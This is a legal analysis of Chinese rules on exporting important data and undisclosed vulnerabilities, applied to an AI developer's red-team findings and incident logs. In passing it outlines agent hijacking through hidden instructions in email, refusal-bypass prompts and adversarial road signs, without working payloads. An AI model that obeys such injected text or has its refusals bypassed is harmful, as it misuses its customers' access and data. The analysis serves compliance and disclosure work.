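Suppose a tester finds a phrasing that makes a chatbot write insults it should refuse. Testers would call this an attack, but it gives nobody access to a computer system, and a consumer chatbot is hardly a key target. The harm falls mainly on the developer's reputation, so the finding is general data.

The answer is less clear for a model that is good at hacking. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said in August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A prompt that switched off such a model's refusals could count as information that assists attacks. How much it would help an attacker depends on how well the refusals worked. The earlier GLM-5.2 never refused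 in CAISI's cyberattack tests, so such a prompt would have added nothing there.

The flaw in item B is more serious. An outsider can take over the agent and use whatever access the customer has given it, perhaps to read files or run code. This is clearly an attack method, so the grade depends on who the customers are. If they are 40 small design studios, a leak would harm those studios, and the report would normally be general data. If they include a ministry, an arms manufacturer or a telecoms operator, the report probably meets all three conditions. Factor (h) mentions supply chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target through one of its suppliers, and the agent's developer is such a supplier.

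The second condition is better read as covering only present customers, including those that received the agent as part of another company's software. The developer may not know who all of these are. An official might also count possible future customers, since a key target could buy the agent next year, but then nearly every serious flaw in business software would meet the condition, and the words "key targets" would exclude almost nothing. Deleting customer names from the report would remove one of the factor's own examples, a list of sensitive customers, but the flaw would work just as well against those customers.

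A weakness in a model used by a power grid is the strongest case for important data, though not every weakness qualifies. Poor forecasts of electricity demand on public holidays are a reliability problem, and an attacker would gain little from knowing about them. If an outsider could feed the model false readings that make it hide an overload, the finding would probably match both (h) and factor (g), on critical infrastructure. The harm would be less direct if human dispatchers checked every recommendation against other instruments.

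A red-team finding that shows how to black out a province could even be core data, because it might well seriously harm national security. An ordinary application to export important data would then not be enough.

### Findings on biological risk

Factor (n) covers data that someone could use to make biological weapons or carry out bioterrorism. In CISTEC's translation, "or" precedes this part of the factor, so the data need not concern laboratories, epidemics or genetic resources. Annex E's national security considerations also include data that could lead to a major infectious disease or a major biosafety risk, so general harm of that kind is enough to make data important.

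A red-team finding on biology usually consists of a prompt and the model's answer. The answer is the more dangerous part if it is correct and gives practical help that ordinary textbooks do not. Developers often need a biologist to judge this, because confident but wrong instructions are of little use. The prompt could be nearly as sensitive if the model is public and the prompt still works, since anyone with the prompt could get the answer.

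Unlike (h), this part of (n) does not require the data to be undisclosed or usable against a key target. A developer therefore has fewer grounds for arguing that a usable protocol falls outside the factor, and it can't sensibly solve the problem by publishing the protocol first. It could instead tell the university what kind of question the model answered, how often, and whether a later version refused. A report with only those facts would do little harm if leaked.

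### Flaws in other companies' software

Red teams also find flaws in products their company did not make, especially when they test how well a model can hack. Z.ai's disclosure ledger lists 2,436 flaws, of which only 53 are public. The company rates 1,097 of the 2,436 as high or critical. The flaws affect 269 open-source projects, and the average flaw went unnoticed for 26.6 years. The public entries include flaws in the Linux kernel, FreeBSD and Apple's Safari browser.

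The technical files behind the undisclosed entries would match (h) very closely. Linux runs on servers worldwide, including many that an official would call key targets, so an attacker with the files might be able to use some immediately. With more than 2,000 files, the developer would also have to either show that none of the flaws mattered or grade each file individually.

The public ledger is harmless by comparison because its totals show how many flaws exist and how severe they are, but not how to exploit the secret ones. The Beijing developer could give the university a similar summary of its own red-team work.

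### Beijing's entry on cars

The car section of Beijing's negative list names undisclosed major vulnerabilities in cars and connected-vehicle products as important data. They are an example under item 8, which covers data that someone could use to damage the supply chain for key connected-vehicle equipment and components in order to launch a cyberattack. Other examples include lists of important customers and undisclosed purchases by operators of critical infrastructure.

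These are the three examples in factor (h), rewritten for cars. Beijing's officials evidently thought (h) was concrete enough to turn into an industry list, and they could write a similar entry for AI agents with few changes. They also kept the connection to an attack, which supports the narrower reading of (h). Under that reading, an undisclosed flaw that only causes static on a car's radio would not be important data just because it was unpublished.

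The list is broader for self-driving vehicles, which have their own section. Item 7 of that section covers security incidents, threat intelligence and "hidden security hazards" in vehicles and their online platforms. It does not require a hazard to be major or undisclosed, though its heading still refers to data on security threats. A red-team report on tricking a self-driving system with altered road signs could therefore be on the list even if the problem seemed minor.

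Officials did not extend this approach to every industry. The medical device section, for example, covers account passwords for important systems and details of remote-control ports, which could help an attacker, but its entries for important data do not mention vulnerabilities. Those in the AI section do not mention them either, and a developer can reasonably argue that the omission was deliberate.

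The car entry could still apply to an AI developer, because a note to that section extends it to companies that supply software to the car industry as well as carmakers. If the Beijing developer's agent also ran in connected cars, a major flaw in it could be a listed vulnerability. If so, the developer could not use the exemption for undesignated data.

### The 2021 rules on vulnerabilities

The industry ministry, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued rules on vulnerabilities in network products on 12 July 2021, effective 1 September. According to Duan and Xie's *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021), the CAC coordinates the system and the industry ministry has general responsibility for it. Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists the rules as in force,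 and Yin and colleagues include them in their 2026 guide to Chinese cybersecurity law.

The rules cover both hardware and software. Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, describes their purpose for providers as getting flaws patched and released in good time and helping users protect themselves. According to the Chinese version of Duan and Xie's review, a provider that learns of a flaw in its product must:

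- verify the flaw immediately, assess how much damage it could do and arrange a fix;
- report it within two days to the industry ministry's platform for sharing information on threats and vulnerabilities;
- immediately tell the provider of any upstream product or component that contains the flaw;
- warn users, including companies that build on the product, if they need to install an update, and help them do so.

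A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or whose violation endangers network security, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The developer should already have reported the flaw in item B if its red team found it more than two days ago. Reporting the flaw is separate from the duty to identify and report important data, although a software company may have to make both reports to the same ministry.

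In Duan and Xie's Chinese summary, Article 4 bans illegally collecting, selling or publishing information on vulnerabilities. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* quotes the article as covering anyone who would "collect, sell, or publish" such information, which can sound like a ban on all vulnerability research. But the rules also encourage providers to pay rewards to people who report flaws, which would make no sense if looking for flaws were forbidden.

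### The ban on telling foreigners

Organisations and individuals that find, collect or publish vulnerabilities have further duties, including not giving undisclosed vulnerability information to any overseas organisation or individual other than the product's provider. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in Safari may therefore tell Apple but not a foreign university.

The ban also affects services that pass reports between researchers and companies. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a platform where users can report AI flaws and coordinate a response among developers, vendors and government agencies. Because FLARE-AI is not the provider of the affected products, a red team in China would break the ban by sending it an undisclosed vulnerability, even if the platform then forwarded the report to the right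 company.

The ban applies whether or not the information is important data. It has no threshold for harm, and no authority has to designate anything first. Information about a flaw that could harm only a few small businesses is general data under the 2024 standard, but the finder still may not send it to a foreign university while the flaw is undisclosed. The exemption for academic cooperation does not lift the ban, because it only removes the export procedures for data. Passing a CAC security assessment would not lift it either, and Duan and Xie's summary mentions no permit that a finder could apply for instead.

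The ban could apply even when no data is exported, such as when a visiting researcher reads a file in Beijing. The 2021 rules refer to the recipients as overseas organisations and individuals. A professor at a Toronto university probably still represents an overseas organisation while in the developer's office, so showing her item B there would be risky.

The developer could object that the ban is aimed at outside researchers, not at a company discussing its own product. Duan and Xie's table lists the ban among the duties of those who find, collect or publish vulnerabilities, and the separate row for providers does not include it. A provider also has good reasons to discuss a flaw, for example with a foreign customer whose systems are in danger.

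But a company can belong to more than one of these groups. Garrigues' *China sets new rules on security vulnerability of network products* (2021) notes that most companies count at least as network operators, and a developer with a red team looks for vulnerabilities as well as selling software. The words "other than the provider" describe who may receive the information and do not exempt a provider that sends it. Applying the ban to providers also fits its purpose, because an unpatched flaw is just as dangerous abroad whichever company revealed it. The developer should assume it is covered. It may still have to warn a foreign customer to install an update, but it can do that without explaining how the attack works.

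The fine for breaking the ban is much smaller than the fine for illegally exporting important data. If an organisation refuses to correct the breach or the case is serious, it has to pay 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The authorities can also suspend its business, close its website or revoke its licences, which could cost an AI company far more.

### Is a weakness in a model a "vulnerability"?

The 2021 rules were written for ordinary hardware and software, and it is unclear whether they cover a chatbot that users can persuade to ignore its restrictions. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that numbers from CVE, the main international system for numbering security flaws, belong to the frameworks and applications around a model. NVIDIA accepts that adversarial prompts and poisoned training data look like vulnerabilities, but says they do not fit the CVE definition.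 NVIDIA develops AI models itself, so it has an interest in the answer, and Chinese regulators do not have to follow CVE policy.

Chinese vulnerability databases accept flaws in AI products. On 2 April 2026, the China National Vulnerability Database (CNNVD) reported a surge of AI-related vulnerabilities over ten days in late March, according to Trivium China's *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026). Trivium China adds that the government remained worried about flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. This is good evidence that a flaw in an agent product can be a vulnerability in the ordinary Chinese sense. It is much weaker evidence that a chatbot's production of forbidden text can be one, because an agent is software with access to files and accounts.

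The CNNVD numbers in Z.ai's ledger are weaker evidence because the recent entries concern conventional software, such as operating systems, a browser and a media library. They show that the database accepts reports of flaws from an AI developer, but not that it accepts reports of flaws in AI models.

China also has a national database for AI security vulnerabilities. The security company Venustech (2026) announced that it was named one of the database's first technical support organisations on 22 September 2026. The database's name suggests that officials see AI vulnerabilities as a separate category, which might include weaknesses in models. But the database could accept reports that the 2021 rules do not require, so its existence does not settle what those rules mean by a vulnerability.

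The duties in the rules are a better guide. They are written for a product with a provider, a flaw that the provider can verify, and a fix that users can install. The flaw in item B fits this pattern, since the developer can change which instructions the agent follows and send customers a new version. A prompt that makes a chatbot swear does not fit well. A red team may find hundreds of such prompts in a week, and small changes in wording can produce hundreds more. Reporting each one to the ministry within two days would make the serious reports hard to find.

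The difficult cases are weaknesses in the model that let an attacker take actions in the surrounding software. If an agent follows hidden text in an email and forwards a customer's files, the model's behavior is part of the cause, but the result is the same as with an ordinary security flaw, so the developer should treat it as a vulnerability. A regulator would be unlikely to accept that the stolen files fell outside the rules because the weak point was a language model.

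A developer that offers its model only through a website can also argue that it provides a service, not a product. The title of the final rules supports this argument a little because it mentions only network products, whereas the 2019 draft, which DigiChina translated, also covered flaws in services and systems. But a hosted agent is made of software, and the final rules also require network operators to fix flaws in their systems. The argument is even weaker for item B if customers have installed the agent on their own computers.

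### How fixing and publishing a flaw changes the answer

A patch reduces the harm that a leak could do, but the ban in the 2021 rules ends only when the information is disclosed. The developer therefore has to disclose the flaw as well as fix it.

| State of the flaw | Could item B be important data? | Does the 2021 ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | Yes, if key targets use the agent | Yes |
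| Patch available, flaw still secret | Yes, if key targets have not installed the patch | Yes |
| Patch available, flaw published | Very unlikely for the published details | Not to the published details |

The rules also normally bar finders from publishing a flaw before the provider offers a fix. When finders publish a flaw, they must also publish the fix or other protective measures. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must assess it with the provider and report to the industry and police ministries, which evaluate the case before release. During major national events, they need the police ministry's consent to publish.

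These restrictions matter most for the power grid. People who find flaws in networks and systems that an operator is using may not publish the details. Once the developer had a fix, it could publish a general notice about its model, but not an account of how an attacker could get into a particular grid company's control room. That part of the finding would stay undisclosed, and the ban would still apply to it.

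A patch for one product may leave others exposed. Carnegie Mellon University points out that a flaw in one model can spread to dozens of products built on the same technology. If a developer's agent runs on another company's model, the developer should tell that company about the flaw and give it time to respond before publishing the finding.

Public notices about security flaws are often only a few paragraphs long, so publishing one does not disclose the full attack that a red-team report may contain, including its exact wording and a script that runs it. The 2021 rules separately forbid finders to publish or provide tools made specifically to exploit vulnerabilities and endanger network security, with no exception for published flaws. A harmless demonstration for researchers may fall outside this ban, but that would be hard to argue for a script that takes over any customer's agent.

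A flaw does not have to appear in a Chinese database to count as public. In its ledger, Z.ai counts a flaw in the network security program Suricata as disclosed, even though it has a CVE number but no CNNVD number.

### Can the developer send item B?

The developer should not send item B to the university now. The flaw is undisclosed, the university is not the product's provider, and an agent that outsiders can take over is very probably a vulnerability under the 2021 rules. These reasons are enough to stop the transfer even if every customer is a small business.

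Whether the report is also important data depends on those customers. If they include government bodies or operators of critical infrastructure, the report matches (h) well, and the developer should ask its regulator about it. If no authority has designated the report or published a list that covers it, the developer does not need a security assessment, but this exemption does not affect the ban.

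The developer should report the flaw to the industry ministry, patch it, give customers time to install the patch and then publish an account of the flaw. It can then send the university a version of item B that contains no more technical detail than the published account. If the university needs something sooner, the developer can send figures on how many flaws its red team found, how severe they were and how long they took to fix, as long as the figures do not reveal how any attack works.

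The university can also run its own tests on the agent, as long as the developer does not tell it where to look. It would then learn of any flaws from its own work and could report them to the developer.

A developer in Chengdu would have to follow the same steps, because the 2021 rules are national.

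## Incident logs and accident records

Most records of a chatbot's failures are not important data, but many still need clearance before export because they describe real people. Item C in the Beijing developer's package is the log of an incident that affected 12,000 users, and it includes details about their health. Some industries have stricter rules, under which an accident record can itself be important data. Those rules can apply to an AI developer if its product runs in a car, for example.

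### Accident records on Beijing's list

Beijing's negative list has its strictest rules for aircraft. It classifies flight recorder data from civil aircraft accidents as important data, along with cockpit recordings, including pilots' conversations with each other and with ground controllers. The list sets no minimum amount, so even a minute of audio counts. Another entry covers data from monitoring an aircraft's condition, such as sensor faults and photographs of damage, even without an accident.

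The aviation section applies to airlines and maintenance companies, among others, but not to aircraft manufacturers. It covers derived data as well as original records. If an airline used an AI system to predict engine faults, a log of the faults the system missed would probably be on the list, because the log would contain sensor readings or data derived from them.

For self-driving companies, the entry on hidden security hazards also covers security incidents and threat intelligence. Another entry covers libraries of accidents and other driving scenarios that are linked to location data and come from either at least 100,000 vehicles or more than a certain length of road in one province. The list does not specify the length.

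It is unclear whether an ordinary crash is a "security incident" under the first of these entries, because *anquan* means both safety and security. The entry's heading refers to threats to vehicles and platforms, and threat intelligence is a term from cybersecurity. A hacker disabling a robotaxi's brakes therefore fits the entry much better than a robotaxi crashing because it failed to recognize a truck.

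Beijing also exempts some self-driving data. A company that tests cars in the city's demonstration zone for advanced self-driving can export data collected there without an assessment, a contract or certification. It must first file under the negative list and process the data as the authorities require. The note does not exclude accident data, so a robotaxi company might be able to export a crash recording from the zone more easily than one from outside it.

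The rules for medical devices depend mostly on how many patients the exported records cover. A company that exports adverse-event reports, which describe harm or possible harm to patients from a device, needs an assessment once the reports cover 100,000 patients in a year. If they cover between 10,000 and 100,000, a standard contract or certification is normally enough. The reports must leave out patients' real names and contact details.

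Some entries do not rely on large numbers. Detailed data on conditions such as AIDS is important data with no stated minimum, and data on the bodies, physiology or behaviour of a particular group can qualify from 10,000 people. These entries matter to some AI companies because the list's definition of a medical device includes software. A program that reads chest scans could be a device, and a record of the tumours it missed could be an adverse-event report.

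### The 2026 rules on car data

China's national guidelines on exporting car data cover software suppliers and self-driving services as well as carmakers, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data* (2026). JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, published a Japanese version of the guidelines' criteria in April 2026. The table shows the criteria most relevant to incident records.

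| Record | When it is important data |
|---|---|
| Footage of a car's surroundings, from tests or ordinary driving | If it meets any one of several conditions, for example that it shows the scene of an accident police attended, shows a military site, comes from at least 100,000 vehicles, or amounts to at least 2,000 hours or 10 million images |
| Information on security threats | If it concerns a high-risk vulnerability or a major cybersecurity or data security incident |
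| Commands that control a vehicle remotely | If the vehicle operates in China, however few vehicles are involved |

Crash footage can be important data because it shows police at work or a sensitive building. None of the conditions for classifying footage depends on whether the car's software failed, so footage of an uneventful drive past the same building would also be important data. A company can therefore sometimes make a crash recording exportable by removing the background.

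Footage is also important data if it shows a face outside the car that measures at least 32 pixels along the shortest side of the box around it, or a number plate that measures at least 16. The law firm Han Kun notes in *行稳致远* (2026) that a separate national standard on car data requires companies to anonymise faces and plates at these sizes. Properly blurred footage should therefore not count as important data under this condition, though it could under another.

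The guidelines' entry on security threats is narrower than Beijing's. According to Han Kun, it covers undisclosed vulnerabilities and information on security incidents, including the attack methods and the attackers. The guidelines rely on official emergency plans to define a "major" incident. Under those plans, Han Kun explains, an incident is usually major if it leaks the personal information of 10 million people or meets another criterion of similar severity. A brief intrusion into one company's test server would normally not qualify as major, but it would still be a "security incident", the term on Beijing's list, in the ordinary sense. A self-driving company in Beijing should ask its district office which wording applies to a minor incident.

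*China's New Vehicle Data Export Guidelines* (Huld, 2026) points out that the guidelines give rules for judging data rather than a list of it. A company might therefore argue that no authority has designated its file as important data. This argument is weak when the rule is numerical, as with 2,000 hours of street footage, because an official has little to decide. It is stronger when the criterion is vague, such as the one covering algorithms that might affect the industry's competitiveness.

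The guidelines also exempt some important data from assessment, including data on security incidents. According to the industry ministry's answers to reporters in February 2026, this exemption applies only if the company is exporting the data to deal with the incident and has already reported the incident to the authorities. A similar exemption covers vulnerabilities.

Suppose hackers break into a carmaker's online platform, and only a supplier in Germany can repair it. The carmaker can report the attack and then send the supplier the logs without an assessment. If the logs are important data, it does need an assessment to send them later to a German university for a study of cyberattacks, because the study is not part of dealing with the incident.

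### AI incidents inside a listed industry

Suppose the Beijing developer's agent also works as an assistant in connected cars, and it misunderstands a message and unlocks 30 parked vehicles. The log contains the unlocking commands. According to Han Kun, commands that remotely control doors, steering or braking are important data regardless of the number of vehicles, so this log would probably need an assessment.

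A written account of the same event would be much easier to export. It could explain that the agent confused two users' requests and unlocked 30 cars, without reproducing any command, location or vehicle number. Researchers who study how agents misread instructions might not need more than that.

The Ministry of Transport takes a similar approach to AI in general. Article 21 of its data security measures, in force since 1 July 2026, requires companies to protect AI-generated data according to its grade. Output from a port's AI scheduling system may therefore be important data if it reveals sensitive port operations, but not simply because AI generated it.

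If the carmaker is the data handler and the developer acts only on its instructions, the carmaker must apply for the assessment. The transport measures also forbid a contractor from passing on a client's data, or training models on it, without the client's consent.

### How far the comparison goes for chatbots

The entries on aircraft and cars do not apply to an ordinary chatbot or office agent. They can serve only as an analogy, for instance if a regulator had to decide whether to designate a chatbot's incident log as important data.

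AI incident logs could be treated like accident records, which officials have already judged sensitive in industries where failures can kill people. AI systems can also cause serious harm, and Annex G of the 2024 standard names AI security as a field that important data may affect. Huld expects more industries to receive detailed guidance like the car industry's. AI could be one of them, and officials writing rules for it would probably start from existing lists.

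The existing important-data entries mostly protect information that a chatbot log does not contain. Crash footage shows streets, police and government buildings. A flight recorder may capture radio traffic with controllers, though Beijing's list gives no reason for including it. If a chatbot invents a court case, the log shows a conversation and a wrong answer. The AI section of Beijing's list also omits incidents.

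Medical devices are a closer comparison for most chatbot failures. When a chatbot gives bad advice about medicine, the person who follows it is the one harmed, and the record is sensitive chiefly because it describes that person's health. Beijing's rules for adverse-event reports treat such records mainly as personal information. Under a similar approach, a company would count the people in a chatbot log before checking it for important data.

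An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it acts on other systems. If attackers took over an office agent and used it to copy files from 500 companies, the log would resemble the threat information in the car guidelines. But those guidelines require a major incident, so the analogy would support designating only the most serious agent logs as important data.

Until an authority publishes rules for AI incidents, a developer outside the listed industries has to judge its logs by the general factors in Annex G, two of which are especially relevant.

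### Logs from critical infrastructure

The examples in factor (g), on critical information infrastructure, include audit logs, emergency plans and system configuration data. An incident record about an AI agent at a power company could contain all of these, because engineers need to know which systems the agent reached, which account it used, and how staff stopped it.

Suppose an agent restarts the wrong server at a regional grid company. The raw log lists server names, network addresses and the agent's commands. It also shows that staff took 47 minutes to notice and that the backup system failed to start. Someone could use much of this to plan an attack, so the log matches (g) well, and disclosing it could directly harm national security. The developer should treat the log as likely important data even though the incident caused no power cut.

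The severity of an incident therefore doesn't reliably indicate how its record should be graded. The record of a serious failure can be harmless if the operator has since replaced the system, while the record of a minor one can reveal a weakness that still exists. Under the transport measures, a change in timeliness is one of the changes that can make a grade out of date. The developer could apply the same reasoning to a ten-year-old log from equipment that the grid company has scrapped.

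Beijing's list has an entry for banks that closely follows (g). It covers audit logs, security defects and emergency plans of critical infrastructure if someone could use them in a cyberattack on that infrastructure. The attack condition narrows the entry, because banks produce enormous numbers of audit logs and most record something as routine as an employee opening a file. The entry supports reading (g) to require that a log both come from important infrastructure and be useful to an attacker.

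A developer can often write a version of an incident record that falls outside (g). For the grid company's incident, it could write a paragraph saying that an agent confused two servers with similar names and that the agent's permissions were too broad. The developer would have to leave out the company's name, the network details and the failed backup. It would also need the company's consent, since the information came from work for an infrastructure operator.

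### Records that could cause an accident

The part of factor (o) on public safety accidents and citizens' lives concerns future harm. A record of a past accident matches (o) only if leaking the record could contribute to another accident or endanger people in some other way.

Suppose an AI system that controls traffic lights gives a green light to cars on two crossing roads, and several people are hurt. If the log shows that anyone could cause the same fault by sending a false signal from a roadside sensor, leaking it could lead to more crashes. But the log wouldn't help anyone cause another accident, however bad the first one was, if the fault came from a damaged cable that workers have since replaced.

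The harm to social order or the public interest also has to be serious. A fault that could disrupt every junction in a large city would probably qualify, but a fault at the gate of one private car park would not, even though it might injure a driver.

The same factor includes data that could set off group activities or affect a group's emotions. This could apply to the log of an incident such as a chatbot sending a false earthquake warning to 2 million people. If the log leaked, it might cause anger at the developer, but anger at a company is not serious harm to social order. The log is more likely to qualify if it contains the false warning in a form that others could circulate as genuine, but the developer could remove the warning and export the rest.

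### Pooling harmless records

Grading under the 2024 standard must take account of combined data, so a collection of incident reports can be important data even if none of the reports would be on its own. A company that grades reports one at a time may miss what can be learned from them together.

An incident database might contain short reports from 200 hospitals, each describing how an AI system for sorting emergency patients stopped working for a few hours. A single report would be of little use to an attacker, but together they might show that 140 of the hospitals depend on the same software component and which hospitals take longest to recover. Someone planning an attack on the health system would find that valuable.

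Under the general standard, a large collection of incident reports counts as important data only if it also directly affects a protected interest. Fifty thousand reports of rude chatbot replies, for example, would reveal nothing dangerous. Developers therefore need to consider what an outsider could learn from the whole collection but not from any single report.

Regulators in some industries use numerical thresholds to decide what counts as important data. A fleet of 100 test cars would reach the guidelines' limit of 2,000 hours after 20 hours of recording per car, even if the cars filmed only ordinary streets. There appears to be no comparable threshold for written reports of AI incidents. The industry guidelines that MLex summarised cover sensitive personal information on more than 100,000 people, and software is among the sectors they include.

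A database can reach such a threshold gradually, so the developer has to check it again as it grows. Article 8 of the transport measures requires a company to regrade data when a change in its scale or use makes the current grade unsuitable. The measures also require companies to keep network logs for at least six months, and logs of security incidents involving important data for at least a year, so companies accumulate collections of data even without intending to. The longer retention period does not make the incident logs themselves important data.

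A company cannot avoid an assessment by splitting a large collection into smaller transfers. The car guidelines and the transport measures both ban this. Removing the dangerous records and keeping them in China is different, because the recipient never gets the full collection.

The rules are less clear when the pooling happens abroad. If 30 Chinese developers each send the university 100 harmless reports, each developer exports only its own reports and may not know what the others have sent. A regulator could still designate such reports as important data. If a Chinese institute collected the reports first and then exported the database, it would be the data handler for the collection and would have to grade it as a whole.

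### Personal information in logs

Incident logs often need a security assessment because they contain personal information, regardless of whether they count as important data. Articles 7 and 8 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's 2024 Provisions set the personal information thresholds for a company that does not run critical infrastructure and whose export falls under no exemption.

| People whose data the company has exported since 1 January | Ordinary personal information | Sensitive personal information |
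|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10,000 | No procedure | Standard contract or certification |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | No procedure | Security assessment |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | Standard contract or certification | Security assessment |
| 1 million or more | Security assessment | Security assessment |

Sensitive personal information has no exemption for small volumes, so exporting even one user's medical history requires a contract or certification. People tell chatbots about illnesses and debts without being asked, so a log that a developer intended as a technical record can contain thousands of health details in the users' own words.

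The thresholds apply to the company's total exports for the year, not to each file. If the developer sent health details about 4,000 people to a contractor in March, sending a log about 7,000 others in August would bring the total to 11,000 and require an assessment. Under Beijing's list, each person counts once, so a user with 40 conversations adds one to the total. The list also excludes people whose data the company exported under certain exemptions, such as the one for emergencies.

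The CAC clarified in early 2026 that when a company crosses a threshold, the assessment also covers personal information the company has already sent under a contract or certification, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026). Later transfers must comply with the assessment's result. In the example above, the developer would have to include the March export in its application.

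A log may still fall under these rules after a company deletes the names. Beijing's list requires companies to remove patients' names and contact details from adverse-event reports, but still counts those patients towards the thresholds. A conversation can also identify its author through details such as a rare disease, a small town and a job at the local school. Information stops being personal only when the company has truly anonymised it, which is difficult with free text.

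### Users abroad and emergencies

Some of the people in a log may be outside China. If 3,000 of the 12,000 users in item C lived in Thailand, the developer might be able to export their part of the log separately, under the exemption for personal information collected abroad. The remaining 9,000 would be below the threshold for an assessment if the developer had exported little other sensitive information that year.

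The exemption would apply most clearly if a Thai subsidiary had collected the conversations and sent them to Beijing for analysis. Its application is less certain if the users typed directly into a service hosted in Beijing, because an official might decide that the developer collected the information in China. Before processing, the developer would also have to separate out any personal information from China, which the exemption does not allow it to add.

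Article 5 exempts personal information that a company must send abroad in an emergency to protect someone's life, health or property. Suppose a Chinese tourist collapses in Bangkok after following a chatbot's advice about her medication. The developer could use the exemption to send the conversation to her hospital at once, but not to send it to a university six months later, when the emergency was over.

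The emergency exemption for personal information does not cover important data. If an AI agent were giving patients the wrong doses in a Chinese hospital and only engineers abroad could stop it, the developer could send them the patients' details. But if the log also contained important data about the hospital's network, the developer could not send that data without an assessment, even with lives at risk. It would have to remove the network data or bring the engineers to China to read the log.

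Carmakers have more freedom because the exemption for reported security incidents in their guidelines covers important data. The ministry justified this exemption partly by the need to protect consumers' lives and property, which would apply equally to a dangerous fault in a medical or industrial AI agent. The 2024 Provisions contain no equivalent exemption for AI companies in general.

Even when an export needs no security assessment, Article 10 still obliges the company to inform the people concerned, obtain their separate consent where the law requires it, and assess how the export could affect them.

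### Can the developer send item C?

The developer cannot send the log (item C) in its current form without a security assessment, because it exceeds the threshold for sensitive information, which applies regardless of the log's grade.

Suppose a developer's chatbot showed users parts of other people's conversations, and the developer has since fixed the fault and published an account of it. The incident log, which covers 12,000 affected users, is probably not important data, because a leak would mainly harm those users. Harm to many people can become harm to the public interest, but the closest thresholds, which Beijing's list and the industry guidelines set for medical records and sensitive information, start at 100,000. The answer could change if the log showed how to get into a hospital's network or identified users at a defence company.

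The outcome could also differ if the chatbot were a registered medical device. Under Beijing's list, an adverse-event report on 12,000 patients needs only a contract or certification, but a university study might not count as adverse-event monitoring. The same section treats physiological data on 10,000 people from a particular group as important data. A device company with this log would therefore need to check with its district office before relying on a contract or certification.

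For an ordinary chatbot, the developer's simplest option is to send statistics. The developer could tell the university how many users the fault affected, how long it lasted, what kinds of information it exposed and how engineers found the cause. If nobody can be identified from the figures, they are not personal information, and the developer can export them as general data.

If the researchers need real conversations, the developer could select 300 that show the fault clearly, remove as much identifying detail as possible and send them under a standard contract or certification. This would not be unlawful splitting if the project needs only those 300 and the rest stay in China. If the developer instead sent 6,000 users' records in December and the other 6,000 in January, each transfer would be below the yearly threshold, but the university would end up with the whole log, and a regulator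 would have good reason to treat the two transfers as one export. A project that needs all 12,000 records should apply for the assessment.

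## How the security assessment works and how often it is passed

An application to export important data can take 57 working days, or more than 11 weeks, and complicated cases can take longer. By March 2025 the CAC had assessed only 44 such applications. It had approved most of them, but the published figures do not show whether any concerned AI.

The Beijing developer can avoid this procedure for most of its package by removing the dangerous and personal material. But suppose the university also wants the raw log from the grid company where the developer's agent restarted the wrong server. An authority has designated the log as important data because it shows the layout of the company's network. The grid company has agreed to the export and repaired its backup system, and the log contains no undisclosed flaw that would trigger the 2021 ban on telling foreigners about vulnerabilities.

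### The self-assessment and the contract

The developer must assess the risks itself before it applies. Article 5 of the CAC's 2022 measures, translated in DigiChina's *Outbound Data Transfer Security Assessment Measures* (2022), requires it to consider whether the export is lawful, proper and necessary, and how much data is involved and how sensitive it is. The developer must also consider whether the university can protect the log, what could go wrong during and after the transfer, and whether its contract with the university deals with those risks.

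Necessity may be the hardest point for a research project to prove. A group studying how agents confuse similar server names needs the agent's commands but has little need for the real network addresses. For personal information, the CAC separately examines whether the export itself, the number of people whose data is included and each type of data are necessary, according to SESEC's *Q&A on China's Data Export Security Management Policies*. The developer would be wise to justify the contents of the grid log in the same detail.

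The contract with the university must cover at least:

- the data, the purpose and method of the export, and what the university will do with the data;
- where and for how long the university will store the data, and what happens to it afterwards;
- limits on passing it to anyone else;
- security measures to take if control of the university changes, or if changes in its country's laws or cybersecurity make the data hard to protect;
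- remedies, liability and how the parties will settle disputes;
- the response to a leak or misuse, including how individuals can protect their rights over personal information.

The limits on passing data on could be a problem for academics, because journals often ask authors to share the data behind a paper. The measures require restrictions but not a complete ban, so the contract could let the group publish its findings while keeping the log private. The developer would also need separate approval before giving the log to a foreign court or police force.

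### From the provincial office to the CAC

The developer submits an application letter, its self-assessment report, the draft contract and any other materials the reviewers need. Since March 2024, it has been able to apply through the online filing system of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The application goes first to the CAC's provincial-level office in Beijing, which checks only whether it is complete. If documents are missing, the office returns the application and must include a full list of what needs fixing.

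The CAC then decides whether to accept the application. If it does, it organises a review with other central government departments, provincial offices and specialist agencies, so officials who understand power grids could help review the log.

The review criteria in Article 8 repeat much of the self-assessment, but reviewers also consider the data protection laws and cybersecurity environment of the university's country. They check whether the university's data protection meets Chinese legal requirements and mandatory national standards. The developer can improve its contract with the university but not the country's laws, so exports to two equally secure universities in different countries could get different results. According to Geopolitechs' translation of the CAC's 2025 answers, important data may leave China if the assessment finds that the export will not endanger national security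 or the public interest.

The reviewers must keep trade secrets in the application confidential. The developer is responsible for the application's accuracy, and if it deliberately submits false material, it fails the assessment and may face legal action. The CAC may end the assessment if the developer refuses, without a good reason, to supply corrections.

| Step | Limit in working days | Running total |
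|---|---|---|
| Provincial office checks that the application is complete | 5 | 5 |
| CAC decides whether to accept it | 7 | 12 |
| CAC completes the assessment and gives a written result | 45, which it can extend | 57 |
| Developer can ask for a re-examination | 15 | 72 |

The first 57 working days amount to 11 weeks and two days if there are no public holidays. This total leaves out the self-assessment, the contract negotiations, any corrections and the time spent passing the file between offices. The CAC can extend its 45 days for cases that are complicated or need more documents. It must give the developer an estimate of the extra time, but the measures set no maximum. Even without an extension, a developer that took the full two months allowed to apply after a designation notice could wait about four and a half months from that notice.

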